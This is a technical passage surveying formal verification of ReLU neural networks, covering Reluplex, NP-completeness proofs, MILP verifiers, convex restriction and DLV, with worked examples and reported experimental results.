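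Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial LP and MILP solver, on eight easy queries. All eight had solutions, and each solver had four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. According to its logs, Gurobi was fast on the queries that required no splitting and timed out on all those that did.

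They then checked ten safety properties, five of which appear below. The times are totals over all the networks in the row.

| Property | Result | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower: the score for no action stays below 1,500 | proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| Other aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
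| Other aircraft far enough away: always "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 network | 50 hours | 548,496 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timed out on 1 network | | |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | counterexample for 1 network | 11 hours | 116,697 |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Half a million splits is far fewer than 2^300 patterns, but 50 hours is a long time to check one property of a network with 300 units.

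The property that timed out on its only network covers almost every distance, angle and speed the system can encounter. Katz and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the size of this region. Their robustness tests show the same effect more cleanly, because the network and the reference input stay the same while the region grows. For one of the five reference inputs, Reluplex proved robustness at every distance it tried:

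| Distance | Time |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds |

A region ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long. For another reference input, Reluplex found adversarial examples at distances of 0.05 and above, each within four minutes.

The method is still in use. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, in which each unit takes its input from a small patch of an image.

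### Why the worst case stays exponential

Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

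To show that the question is hard, they turned a standard NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into a question about a network. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and it asks whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that the negation of x is 1 - x. For a clause with entries p, q and r, a single ReLU then computes

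1 - max(0, 1 - p - q - r)

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values. The sum equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true, so a fast verifier could solve 3SAT quickly.

But the inputs of a network can take any value between 0 and 1. To exclude the values in the middle, Katz and colleagues added an extra output for each input x,

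max(0, epsilon - x) + max(0, x - 1 + epsilon)

and required it to lie between 0 and epsilon, where epsilon is a tiny number. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that this check fails, because every x between 0 and 1 passes it. Consider the clauses "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x", which cannot both be true. The input x = 1/2 passes the check, and each clause then has entries adding up to 1.5, so the network counts both as true. Sälzer and Lange replaced the check with

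max(0, 1/2 - x) + max(0, x - 1/2) - 1/2

and required it to equal 0, which happens only when x is 0 or 1.

The proof that the question belongs to NP also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, since a computer can check it by running the network. But a certificate must be short, and they did not show that whenever a counterexample exists, one can be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which takes one bit per unit. A computer checks the pattern by solving the single LP that belongs to it. In the small network, the pattern "on, on" certifies that y can exceed 1.9.

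*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) then closed the original gap about certificates as well. An LP with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution always has a short one, so a short counterexample exists whenever any does. Katz and colleagues had published a longer version of their paper in 2021. It repaired the 3SAT argument in a different way but left the gap about certificates open, though the result itself was never in serious doubt.

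The corrected proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the number of LPs is bounded too, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

Simplifying the network in other ways does not help much. Sälzer and Lange proved that the question remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and, separately, when the weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) covers the problem of deciding whether the output of a network with one hidden layer stays below a threshold everywhere in a region, which is the form of the question about the small network. This problem is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for "for every" questions, for any threshold and any region that isn't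 completely flat.

These results concern the worst case, and only experiments can show how long a solver needs for a particular trained network.

### A faster MILP verifier

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) solved its MILPs with Gurobi, which had earlier done poorly against Reluplex, and reported times two to three orders of magnitude shorter than those of Reluplex. The task was to find the nearest adversarial example for small digit classifiers with two or three hidden layers of 20 units. The Reluplex times came from another group's paper, so the two programs may not have run on comparable machines, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

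Much of the difference probably comes from the encoding. Katz and colleagues had given Gurobi the same "very large" constant for every unit, which works like the bounds of -1,000 and 1,000 above. Tjeng and colleagues computed separate values of l and u for each unit, starting with interval arithmetic because it takes little computation. If that shows that a unit is always on or always off, the verifier adds no variable d. It solves LPs to get tighter bounds only for the remaining units. In the first hidden layer interval arithmetic is always enough, because the inputs vary independently and so the range it gives is exact.

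They removed the ideas one at a time to measure what each contributes, using a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and letting each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Mean time per image | Images timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.5 seconds | none |
| LPs for every bound, without interval arithmetic first | 7.8 seconds | none |
| Bounds computed for all possible images, not just the region | 58 seconds | 0.47% |
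| One symmetric bound per unit in place of separate l and u | 4,598 seconds | 3% |

In the last version, each unit keeps its own bound M, the larger of -l and u, and the encoding uses -M and M. The small network's bounds are already symmetric, so its encoding doesn't change. But a unit whose z lies between -0.1 and 2 gets a lower bound of -2. With symmetric bounds, the verifier ran about 1,300 times slower and spent 97% of its time computing bounds before the main search began. Three earlier MILP verifiers used symmetric bounds, but none had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues could only estimate their speed from this experiment.

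The full verifier settled all 10,000 test images for that classifier in about 10 hours on eight processors. For 4.38% of the images, either the classifier was already wrong or an adversarial example existed, and the verifier proved that the others had none. Projected gradient descent, a strong attack that follows the network's slope towards a wrong answer, found failures on only 4.11%. The gap was wider for a classifier of the same design whose training and test allowed changes of 0.4. The attack found failures on 39.22% of images and the exact verifier on 48.98%, so relying on the attack alone would have overstated that classifier's robustness by nearly 10 percentage points.

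Their largest network was a colour-image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, and the verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. The proofs are less useful than the network's size suggests, because the classifier mislabels 72.93% of the images even without an attack. It was trained with a method that sacrifices accuracy to make proofs easier.

Verification time also depends on the solver. On the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, the mean time was 3.5 seconds with Gurobi, 19 with the open-source solver Cbc and 36 with GLPK, the solver Reluplex was built on. GLPK also timed out on almost 4% of the images.

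### Why unstable units matter more than size

Tjeng and colleagues also counted the ReLUs their verifier could not prove stable, averaged over the test images. They tested all the digit networks in the table with changes of 0.1 per pixel, and the colour-image network with changes of 8/255. The fourth column gives the average number of wrong labels, out of nine, that the bounds alone ruled out.

| Network and training method | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels ruled out | Mean time |
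|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 seconds |
| Fully connected, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 seconds |
| Convolutional, LP bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 seconds |
| Convolutional, adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 seconds |
| Large convolutional, LP bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 seconds |
| Colour images, LP bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 seconds |

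The total number of ReLUs barely predicts verification time. The network that took longest to verify has 500 units, and the two networks with 4,804 units have the same design but differ in time by a factor of 39. The slower of those two has more than four times as many unstable units.

A stable unit adds almost no work for the solver. If z is never negative in the region, the verifier can replace the ReLU with a = z, and if z is never positive, with a = 0. Both are linear, so neither needs a variable d. Only unstable units multiply the number of patterns. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that proving ten more units stable divides the worst-case number of patterns by 2^10, or 1,024.

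This also explains why the size of the region matters so much. At the input (0.5, 0), both pre-activations of the small network are 0.5, and moving the input changes each by at most twice the distance moved. Within a distance of 0.25, both units are therefore always on, so the network reduces to 2·x1 and one LP is enough to answer any question about it. At a larger distance, both units of the same network become unstable.

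Counting unstable units exactly is hard. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) argues that deciding whether a ReLU is stable is itself NP-complete. If another ReLU is added after a network's output, deciding whether that unit is ever on means deciding whether the output is ever positive. The numbers in the table are therefore upper limits that depend on how tight the bounds are. Units that interval arithmetic leaves undecided may turn out to be stable under the tighter bounds from an LP.

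Training can lower the count, because it depends on the weights. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) identifies the main speed bottleneck of exact verification as the number of ReLUs a verifier must branch on, and adds a term to training that rewards stable units. Tjeng and colleagues tried a cruder change to their slowest network, setting the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero. The mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the error on ordinary test images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. In both cases the proof applies to the altered network, not to a version already deployed. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) leaves the network unchanged and looks for units that become stable in part of the region, which helps the modern case-splitting methods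 covered in a later section.

The colour-image network in the last row of the table has by far the most unstable units, yet it took only 15 seconds on average, so the count alone is not a reliable guide to solving time. Tjeng and colleagues found that the time also depends on how many wrong labels the bounds rule out, which was about seven of nine for this network and none for the slowest one. The colour-image classifier's low accuracy may also matter, since the images it gets wrong, which are the majority, need no proof. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) treats the share of unstable units as one of several measures of difficulty. Another is how close the network comes to violating the property, because a narrow margin can force a solver to split many more times before its bounds are tight enough.

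## What happens when a linear program fixes every ReLU in its current state?

An exact verifier may have to solve an LP for each of many activation patterns. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) solved only one per input, the LP for the reference input's activation pattern. Their paper came out a year before Katz and colleagues published Reluplex.

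Their method runs the reference input through the network and, for each ReLU, keeps only the half of the either/or condition that this input satisfies:

- z ≤ 0 and a = 0, if the reference input turns the unit off
- z ≥ 0 and a = z, if the reference input turns it on

The conditions on z limit the search to inputs with the same activation pattern as the reference input. These inputs form the reference input's linear region, where the network computes a single linear formula.

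The corresponding formula in the paper appears to swap the two outputs, so that an off unit outputs its negative pre-activation and an on unit outputs 0. As written, it would make the small network output -0.4 at (-0.2, 0) instead of 0. A NeurIPS reviewer wrote that the conditions in one equation, probably this one, looked switched, but the published version still has the error. The paper's formula for the full "or" condition is correct, so this is most likely a writing error.

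### The small network again

In this section the small network puts an input in the second class if y is at least 0.5. Take the reference input (-0.5, 0.75), which turns the first unit on and the second off. The LP is to minimise r subject to

- x1 lies within r of -0.5, and x2 within r of 0.75
- z1 = x1 + x2, z1 ≥ 0 and a1 = z1
- z2 = x1 - x2, z2 ≤ 0 and a2 = 0
- a1 + a2 ≥ 0.5

The answer is r = 0.125, at the input (-0.375, 0.875). This is also the true robustness radius.

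The method fails at the reference input (-0.2, 0). Both pre-activations are -0.2, so both units are off and y is 0 throughout the linear region, which is the left triangle of the square. The last line of the LP becomes 0 ≥ 0.5, so the LP has no solution. But the input (0.15, 0.35) has z1 = 0.5 and z2 = -0.2, which gives y = 0.5. This input is an adversarial example at distance 0.35, and none is closer. An attack that follows the slope of y would also get stuck at (-0.2, 0), because the slope there is 0.

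### Restriction and relaxation err in opposite directions

Bastani and colleagues call their approach convex restriction and describe it as, in a sense, the opposite of convex relaxation. Fixing a ReLU's state drops half of an "or", which can only remove solutions. The nearest adversarial example among those that remain can't be closer than the nearest one overall, so the computed radius is never smaller than the true one. A relaxation adds solutions, so its computed radius is never larger than the true one.

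| | Restriction | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| What the LP allows | some of the network's real behaviours | all of them, plus some impossible ones |
| Computed radius | at least the true radius | at most the true radius |
| If the LP has a solution | it is a real adversarial example | it may be impossible in the real network |
| If the LP has no solution | adversarial examples may exist elsewhere | no adversarial example exists |

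Therefore, only the relaxation can prove a network robust. At (-0.2, 0), interval arithmetic, which is a relaxation, proves that no adversarial example is closer than 0.225. The true radius is 0.35, and the restricted LP gives no radius.

The terms are easy to confuse. One NeurIPS reviewer called the method a convex relaxation, and another could not tell whether it was an approximation or an exact reformulation.

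The restricted LP can also return a radius that is too large. Take a network with one input x and the output

y = max(0, 1 - x) + 6·max(0, x - 0.1)

and let the class change when y reaches 1.4. At the reference input x = 0, the first unit is on and the second is off. With those states fixed, y is 1 - x, which reaches 1.4 at x = -0.4, so the LP reports a radius of 0.4. In the other direction the second unit turns on at 0.1, and y reaches 1.4 at x = 0.2. The true radius is half the reported one.

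A tool that treats the LP's radius as a guarantee can therefore be wrong. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey with its own implementations of many methods, includes this one under the name ILP. Its code correctly returns "unknown" if the LP has no solution, but it returns "holds" if the LP's adversarial example lies outside the input region. For the one-input network and the region from -0.3 to 0.3, it would return "holds" although x = 0.2 is an adversarial example, so this implementation is unsound by the definition used here.

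The linear region can still give a small guarantee. The LP finds the nearest adversarial example inside the region, and any outside it must be at least as far away as the region's edge. The smaller of these two distances is a lower bound on the true radius, provided the LP has checked every wrong label. For the one-input network the edge is at 0.1, so the guarantee is 0.1. For the small network at (-0.2, 0) it is also 0.1, against a true radius of 0.35. *Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) uses this structure to build certificates that are quick to compute even for very deep networks.

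### Checking only one wrong label

To save time, Bastani and colleagues solved an LP only for the label with the second-highest score at the reference input, rather than one for each wrong label. This introduced a second overestimate.

The runner-up label need not be the easiest one to reach. Suppose that, as an input x moves away from 0, the correct class keeps a score of 1, a second class scores 0.9 + 0.1x and a third scores 0.5 + 2x. The second class is the runner-up at x = 0, but it reaches a score of 1 only at x = 1, while the third reaches it at x = 0.25. Checking only the runner-up therefore gives a radius four times too large, even though this network has no ReLUs. Solving one LP per wrong label would remove this error but not the one caused by fixing the ReLUs.

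### Adding constraints only when needed

The LP has one sign condition for every ReLU, but most of them don't affect the answer. In a toy network with eight hidden units that Bastani and colleagues used as an illustration, only two of the eight conditions bounded the linear region.

They therefore solved the LP without the inequalities, added those the solution violated, and solved again, repeating until the solution violated none. That solution is also optimal for the full LP, because adding the remaining constraints cannot improve the optimum. The loop must end because there are finitely many constraints to add. For the small network at (-0.5, 0.75), the first solution already satisfies both sign conditions.

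On a version of LeNet, a convolutional digit classifier, with ReLUs in place of sigmoids, this cut the time per image from over two minutes to about 1.5 seconds. All 10,000 MNIST test images would take about four hours instead of two weeks.

### What the method found on digits

Bastani and colleagues summarised robustness with two statistics. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose radius is at most a chosen limit, here 20 steps on the 255-step pixel scale. Adversarial severity is the average radius of those inputs, so a lower value means a less robust network. Because the LP never underestimates a radius, it may underestimate the frequency but never overestimates it.

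They compared the LP with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that earlier researchers had used to find adversarial examples. They also retrained LeNet for one or two rounds on adversarial examples from each method. The table shows the original network and the networks after two rounds.

| Network | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by LP | Severity by L-BFGS | Severity by LP |
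|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Retrained on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| Retrained on LP examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

On the original network, the LP found more than five times as many vulnerable images in about the same time per image. A third method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, found one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images, so testing LeNet with that method alone would have made it look almost perfectly robust.

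In the second row, retraining on L-BFGS examples cut the frequency by a quarter when measured by L-BFGS, but barely changed it when measured by the LP. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to one algorithm's adversarial examples. A NeurIPS reviewer replied that they were still measuring with their own algorithm. That is a fair objection to the third row, where the drop from 7.15% to 5.03% was measured by the same LP that supplied the training examples. The frequency measured by L-BFGS also fell in that row, but by less, from 1.32% to 1.12%.

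The comparison has other weak points. Images store whole-number pixel values but the LP allows fractions, so rounding an adversarial example can make the network classify it correctly again. Bastani and colleagues therefore required a margin of 3.0 in favor of the wrong label when generating training examples. For L-BFGS they used only 0.15, because it found far fewer examples with a larger margin. Another reviewer noted that they had not shown that their reproduction of the earlier L-BFGS method was correct.

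Severity is also hard to interpret, as a third reviewer pointed out. If two inputs have radii of 5 and 19, the severity is their average, 12. If retraining raises the 19 to 21, the second input drops out of the average and the severity falls to 5, although neither input became easier to attack. This may be why the network retrained on LP examples has a worse severity, as measured by the LP, even though its frequency improved.

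### A 23-layer network

Bastani and colleagues also applied the method to network-in-network, a 23-layer classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs with 91.31% accuracy. Each image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. The adversarial frequency was 61.5%, and the vulnerable images typically needed changes of only about three steps per pixel (a severity of 2.82). Both overestimates make the network look more robust than it is, so the true frequency is at least 61.5%. The method can therefore give strong evidence against robustness, although it cannot prove it.

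One round of retraining lowered the frequency only to 59.6% and raised the severity to 3.88, while accuracy fell to 90.35%. Bastani and colleagues thought substantial improvement would need new techniques. They gave no L-BFGS results for this network, so it is unclear whether the LP's advantage carries over to photographs. A reviewer doubted that a method taking 15 seconds per example could supply enough training data for ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

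The speed made it possible to examine a network this deep when exact solvers had trouble with a few hundred ReLUs. The advantage soon shrank on digits, because the exact verifier by Tjeng and colleagues took only a few seconds per image on some classifiers.

### From one linear region to many

The reviewers' main objection was that the nearest adversarial example may lie outside the linear region. The obvious remedy is to solve the LP in other regions too. For the small network at (-0.2, 0), one more LP is enough. The nearby input (0, 0.1) turns the first unit on and leaves the second off. Solving the LP for that region, still measuring distance from (-0.2, 0), gives (0.15, 0.35) and the true radius.

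Solving the problem in every region would give the exact radius for any ReLU network. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) bounds the running time of geometric verifiers such as GeoCert by the number of regions, which can be exponentially large, multiplied by the time to solve one convex program.

The attack in Croce and Hein's *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) picks random points near the best adversarial examples found so far and solves the problem in each point's region. Moving systematically to neighbouring regions doesn't work well, because the best point in a region usually lies where many of its boundaries meet, and too many regions touch that point to check them all. The attack measures straight-line distance, so each problem is a quadratic program instead of an LP. On two small digit networks, it matched the exact optimum from a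 MILP solver on all 50 test images.

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness using established attacks*, moved the computation to graphics processors and scaled it to networks with over 2.8 million neurons. On one digit classifier, projected gradient descent with 10,000 random starts left 53.6% of the test images apparently robust at a straight-line distance of 2, while their attack left 3.2%. On CIFAR-10, an established attack by Carlini and Wagner did slightly better on average than theirs. As with the single LP, these percentages are only upper limits on the true robustness.

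The LP for a fixed pattern has also been used outside verification, to search for the input that maximises a network's output. *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (2024) describes a search that solves the LP for one region, steps just past the best point into the next region and repeats. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, a follow-up with the same main title, replaced the LPs with gradient steps. Each gradient step finds a worse point than an LP does but takes much less computation, and the gradient search outperformed the LP search as the networks grew. The tests used networks with random initial weights, so the result may not carry over fully to trained ones.

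Verifiers also have ways to look for counterexamples that take less computation. The case-splitting verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) repeatedly runs adversarial attacks with different settings and tests the inputs at which its relaxation comes closest to violating the property.

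## What does searching only the most extreme dimensions contribute?

The LP for one activation pattern lets every input dimension vary but covers only one linear region. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) instead presents DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a tool that runs the real network, whatever its activation functions, but changes only a small share of the values in a layer and holds the rest fixed. This made it possible to examine VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory.

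### Moving through a region in steps

DLV takes a reference input and a layer that the user chooses, either the input layer or a hidden one, and draws a box around the layer's activations for that input. Huang and colleagues assume that a person would give everything in the box the same class, so any class change inside it counts as an error. This assumption makes sense for pixels, but *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"*, a post on decomposition.al, asks what it could mean for a hidden layer, since hardly anyone can look at a list of activations and judge what it shows.

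A box contains infinitely many points, so DLV moves through it in steps. A manipulation adds a fixed amount to some units, subtracts it from others and leaves the rest alone. DLV applies manipulations one after another until the next step would leave the box, which produces a sequence called a ladder. Together the ladders visit every point of a grid. If the network assigns every grid point the same class, DLV reports the reference input safe for that box and those manipulations.

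For the small ReLU network with the class boundary at 1.9, a reference input of (0, 0) and a step of 1, eight manipulations lead to the other eight points of a 3-by-3 grid. At three of these points, including (1, 0), y is 2, so DLV would find an adversarial example.

A coarse grid can also miss a class change. Huang and colleagues show this with a network that sorts points in a plane by whether they lie above or below a curve. It has three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and is more than 99% accurate. Around the input (3.59, 1.11), they let each coordinate move by 1 in a single step. All nine grid points have the same class, so DLV reports the input safe at the input layer, even though the box they span contains points of the other class.

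DLV then repeats the search one layer deeper. In this example it picks two of the 20 units in the first hidden layer, lets them move by 3.6 and 3.52, and searches that region in steps. One of the points it reaches corresponds to an input with a different class, so the second search finds a class change that the first one missed.

For this to work in general, the deeper box must cover the earlier one, and some sequence of deeper steps must reproduce each earlier step. Huang and colleagues prove (their Theorem 3) that if both conditions hold and the deeper layer is found safe, the earlier layer is also safe for its manipulations. In practice, meeting the second condition exactly led to steps so small that the search required too much computation. DLV therefore accepts sequences that reproduce a step to within a tolerance the user sets. In the image experiments this tolerance was 1, as large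 as the step itself.

### Which units DLV picks

DLV computes the average activation of the layer and picks the units whose activations are furthest above or below it. Suppose four units output 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.1. The average is 0.6, so DLV picks the unit at 2.1 first and the unit at 0 second, even though the latter may be switched off. For each unit it has chosen, DLV then picks the most extreme of the units in the next layer that take input from it.

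Huang and colleagues reason that extreme activations represent more explicit knowledge, so changing them is more likely to change the class. They also tried choosing units by derivatives computed across several layers, which worked less well in their experiments, but they give no figures.

The rule ignores the weights that lead out of a unit. Suppose the next layer computes 0.1 times the fourth activation plus 5 times the third, and the class changes when this sum exceeds 2. At the reference input the sum is 1.21. If DLV can change only its two chosen units, each by up to 1, the sum never exceeds 1.31 and DLV reports the input safe. But raising the third unit from 0.2 to 0.4 brings the sum to 2.21 and changes the class. Choosing units by derivative would have selected the third unit. However, derivatives describe only very small changes and DLV takes large steps, which may be why this method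 did worse in practice.

Modern verifiers also score units, but only to decide which to split first, so a bad score costs them time and drops no cases.

### Sigmoids without an encoding

When DLV changes a hidden layer, it has to find an input that produces the new activations. For a sigmoid it applies the inverse function, ln(a / (1 - a)). If the small sigmoid network's two units should output 0.7 and 0.6, their pre-activations must be 0.847 and 0.405, so x1 is 0.626 and x2 is 0.221. The exponential that exact encodings can't handle causes no trouble here, because DLV applies it only to known numbers. However, each calculation checks only one point, whereas a solver that narrows ranges can rule out infinitely many points at once.

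ReLUs are harder to invert because an output of 0 can come from any pre-activation that isn't positive, so DLV uses the SMT solver Z3 to look for a suitable input. Sometimes none exists. A handwritten digit has 784 pixels and the first hidden layer of the MNIST network has 21,632 units, so most combinations of activations match no image, and DLV discards them.

### The count of manipulations

Each chosen unit can go up, go down or stay where it is, so d chosen units allow 3^d - 1 manipulations, leaving out the one that changes nothing. Two units allow 8, and 150 units allow about 4 × 10^71. Changing all 21,632 units would allow about 10^10,321, so freezing most of the layer greatly reduces the number of manipulations but still leaves far too many to search.

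DLV therefore also assumes that small groups of units, which Huang and colleagues call features, act independently. In the image experiments each feature had five units, so the 150 units formed 30 features with 242 manipulations each, or 7,260 in total.

Testing each hidden unit separately can miss a class change, even in the small ReLU network. At the reference input (-0.5, 0.75), the hidden units output 0.25 and 0. If the class boundary is y = 1.5 and each unit can rise by 0.75, raising either one alone gives y = 1, but raising both gives y = 1.75, which crosses the boundary. The actual input (0.875, 0.125) produces this combined change.

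DLV reduces this risk by working through the features in sequence, but a single sequence, which Huang and colleagues call single-path search, still tries only some of the combinations. Their multi-path search tries many orders using Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling method that spends more of its trials on the branches that look most promising. It can find adversarial examples closer to the original image, but it may take longer.

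### Experiments on images

On MNIST, Huang and colleagues used a classifier with 600,810 parameters and more than 99% accuracy. DLV could change up to 150 units in the first hidden layer, each by 1 in either direction. It found a class change for most images by changing at most 100 units, and for some by changing at most 30, in at most several minutes per image. With a limit of 40 units, it searched the whole network for some images, found no class change, and reported them safe at every layer.

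For colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the limit was 500 units, and finding an adversarial example took between a few seconds and 20 minutes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can see the changes in these images.

In VGG16, DLV could change 20,000 of the 3,211,264 units in the second layer, about 0.6%. Changing 6,346 units made the network classify one picture of a street sign as a "bird house". Another kept its class through all 20,000, so DLV reported it safe. Grouping the units in fives gives 4,000 features and about 968,000 manipulations, a tiny fraction of the 3^20,000 combinations. According to the post on decomposition.al, it is also doubtful whether the street-sign changes should count as adversarial, because they are obvious to a person.

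Huang and colleagues compared single-path search with two attacks on 500 random MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack that Bastani and colleagues had also tried. JSMA uses partial derivatives to pick a few pixels to change. The distances below are averages over the adversarial examples each method found.

| Method | Images with a class change found | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance |
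|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, step 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, step 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, 75 units | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV, 150 units | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, 450 units | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA, setting 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, setting 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

FGSM was the fastest. DLV took one to two minutes per image. JSMA took about ten minutes, but it tried all ten classes, so Huang and colleagues consider it similar in speed to DLV.

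As an attack, DLV at its largest setting did about as well as the other methods, but JSMA found closer examples more often. That is some evidence against the extreme-dimension rule, since JSMA uses derivatives to choose which pixels to change. But DLV changed hidden units rather than pixels, so the selection rule may not explain the difference.

The DLV rows matter more for verification. With 75 units, DLV found no class change on 47.7% of the images, and with 450 units, on only 2%. So for at least 45.7% of the images, the 75-unit search found no class change but the 450-unit search did. Failure to find a class change in the smaller search is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the layer.

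### What a "safe" result proves

The abstract of the DLV paper claims that the search is guaranteed to find any adversarial example that exists for the chosen region and manipulations. Two theorems support this claim. Theorem 1 states that if the class is the same everywhere in the region, DLV will find no class change, whichever manipulations it uses. Any class change DLV finds there is therefore real, although DLV still has to match it to an actual image.

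Users care more about the converse, that a region is safe if the search finds nothing. Theorem 2 proves this only if the manipulations are minimal, meaning that no step skips over a point whose class differs from the classes at both ends of the step. But showing that a step is minimal is close to the original verification problem, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is not practical. They rely instead on the fact that digital images have whole-number pixel values, so a search can refine its steps until each one changes a pixel by a single level and no other digital image lies between its ends.

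Their image experiments didn't refine that far. They moved each hidden unit by one step of size 1, while the pixels ranged from 0 to 1. Nobody showed that these steps were minimal, so Theorem 2 doesn't support the "safe" results reported for MNIST or VGG16.

Even with minimal steps, the theorem covers only the chosen box, in which every unit outside the searched dimensions keeps its exact value. Goodfellow and Papernot objected that DLV gives no absolute guarantee, because an adversarial example could evade detection by using a unit that DLV had assumed to be irrelevant. The claim in the abstract is consistent with this objection because it is limited to the given region, but it falls well short of robustness around an image. Changing one pixel usually changes many units in the next layer, so most images close to the reference input also change units that DLV has frozen and, read strictly,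 fall outside a box in a hidden layer.

DLV is therefore an unsound verifier if "safe" means that no adversarial example exists nearby. Searching every unit would remove this objection, but Huang and colleagues write that verification is exponential in the number of features and "has prohibitive complexity for larger images".

### Replacing the assumption about steps

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes how later work ensured that manipulations were minimal by using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes.

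In the small ReLU network, moving each input by at most r changes y by at most 2r. A grid with spacing 0.4 over the square puts every point within 0.2 of a grid point in each coordinate, so y there differs by at most 0.4 from its value at that grid point. The largest value of y at the 36 grid points is 2, so y cannot exceed 2.4 anywhere, which proves that it stays below 2.5. With 784 inputs, a grid with six values for each would have about 10^610 points.

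*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) treats the search of such a grid as a game between two players. One picks a feature, meaning a group of pixels, and the other changes pixels within it. The features together contain every pixel, so any pixel can change. If the players cooperate, the best result is the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid, which approximates the robustness radius with a bounded error. If the first player works against the second, the result shows how much restricting changes to certain features can protect the image.

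Their tool, DeepGame, uses Monte Carlo tree search to find adversarial examples, which give upper bounds on the radius, and a separate exhaustive-style search (Admissible A*) to compute lower bounds that rise as it runs. Searching the full space is intractable, so the two bounds may still be far apart when a user stops the program. Tight Lipschitz constants are also hard to estimate, so Wu and colleagues assume that some constant exists and use a fixed step. Their error bound applies only if that step is small enough for the network.

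### Guarantees for a few changed pixels

Restricting verification to a few dimensions is also sound if the limit applies to the attacker instead of the search. The attacker may change any t pixels by any amount, and the verifier has to consider every possible set of t pixels. The number of changed pixels is the Hamming distance, or L0 norm. Wu and colleagues note that their own guarantees do not extend to the L0 norm.

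Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, proved that computing robustness, measured by the number of pixels that must change, is NP-hard. They proposed bounds that tighten as the computation runs. For each set of t pixels, their method tries a grid of values and records the largest drop in the network's confidence in the correct class. If none of these changes alters the predicted class, the lower bound rises to t. To find an upper bound, the method applies the most damaging changes together until the class changes.

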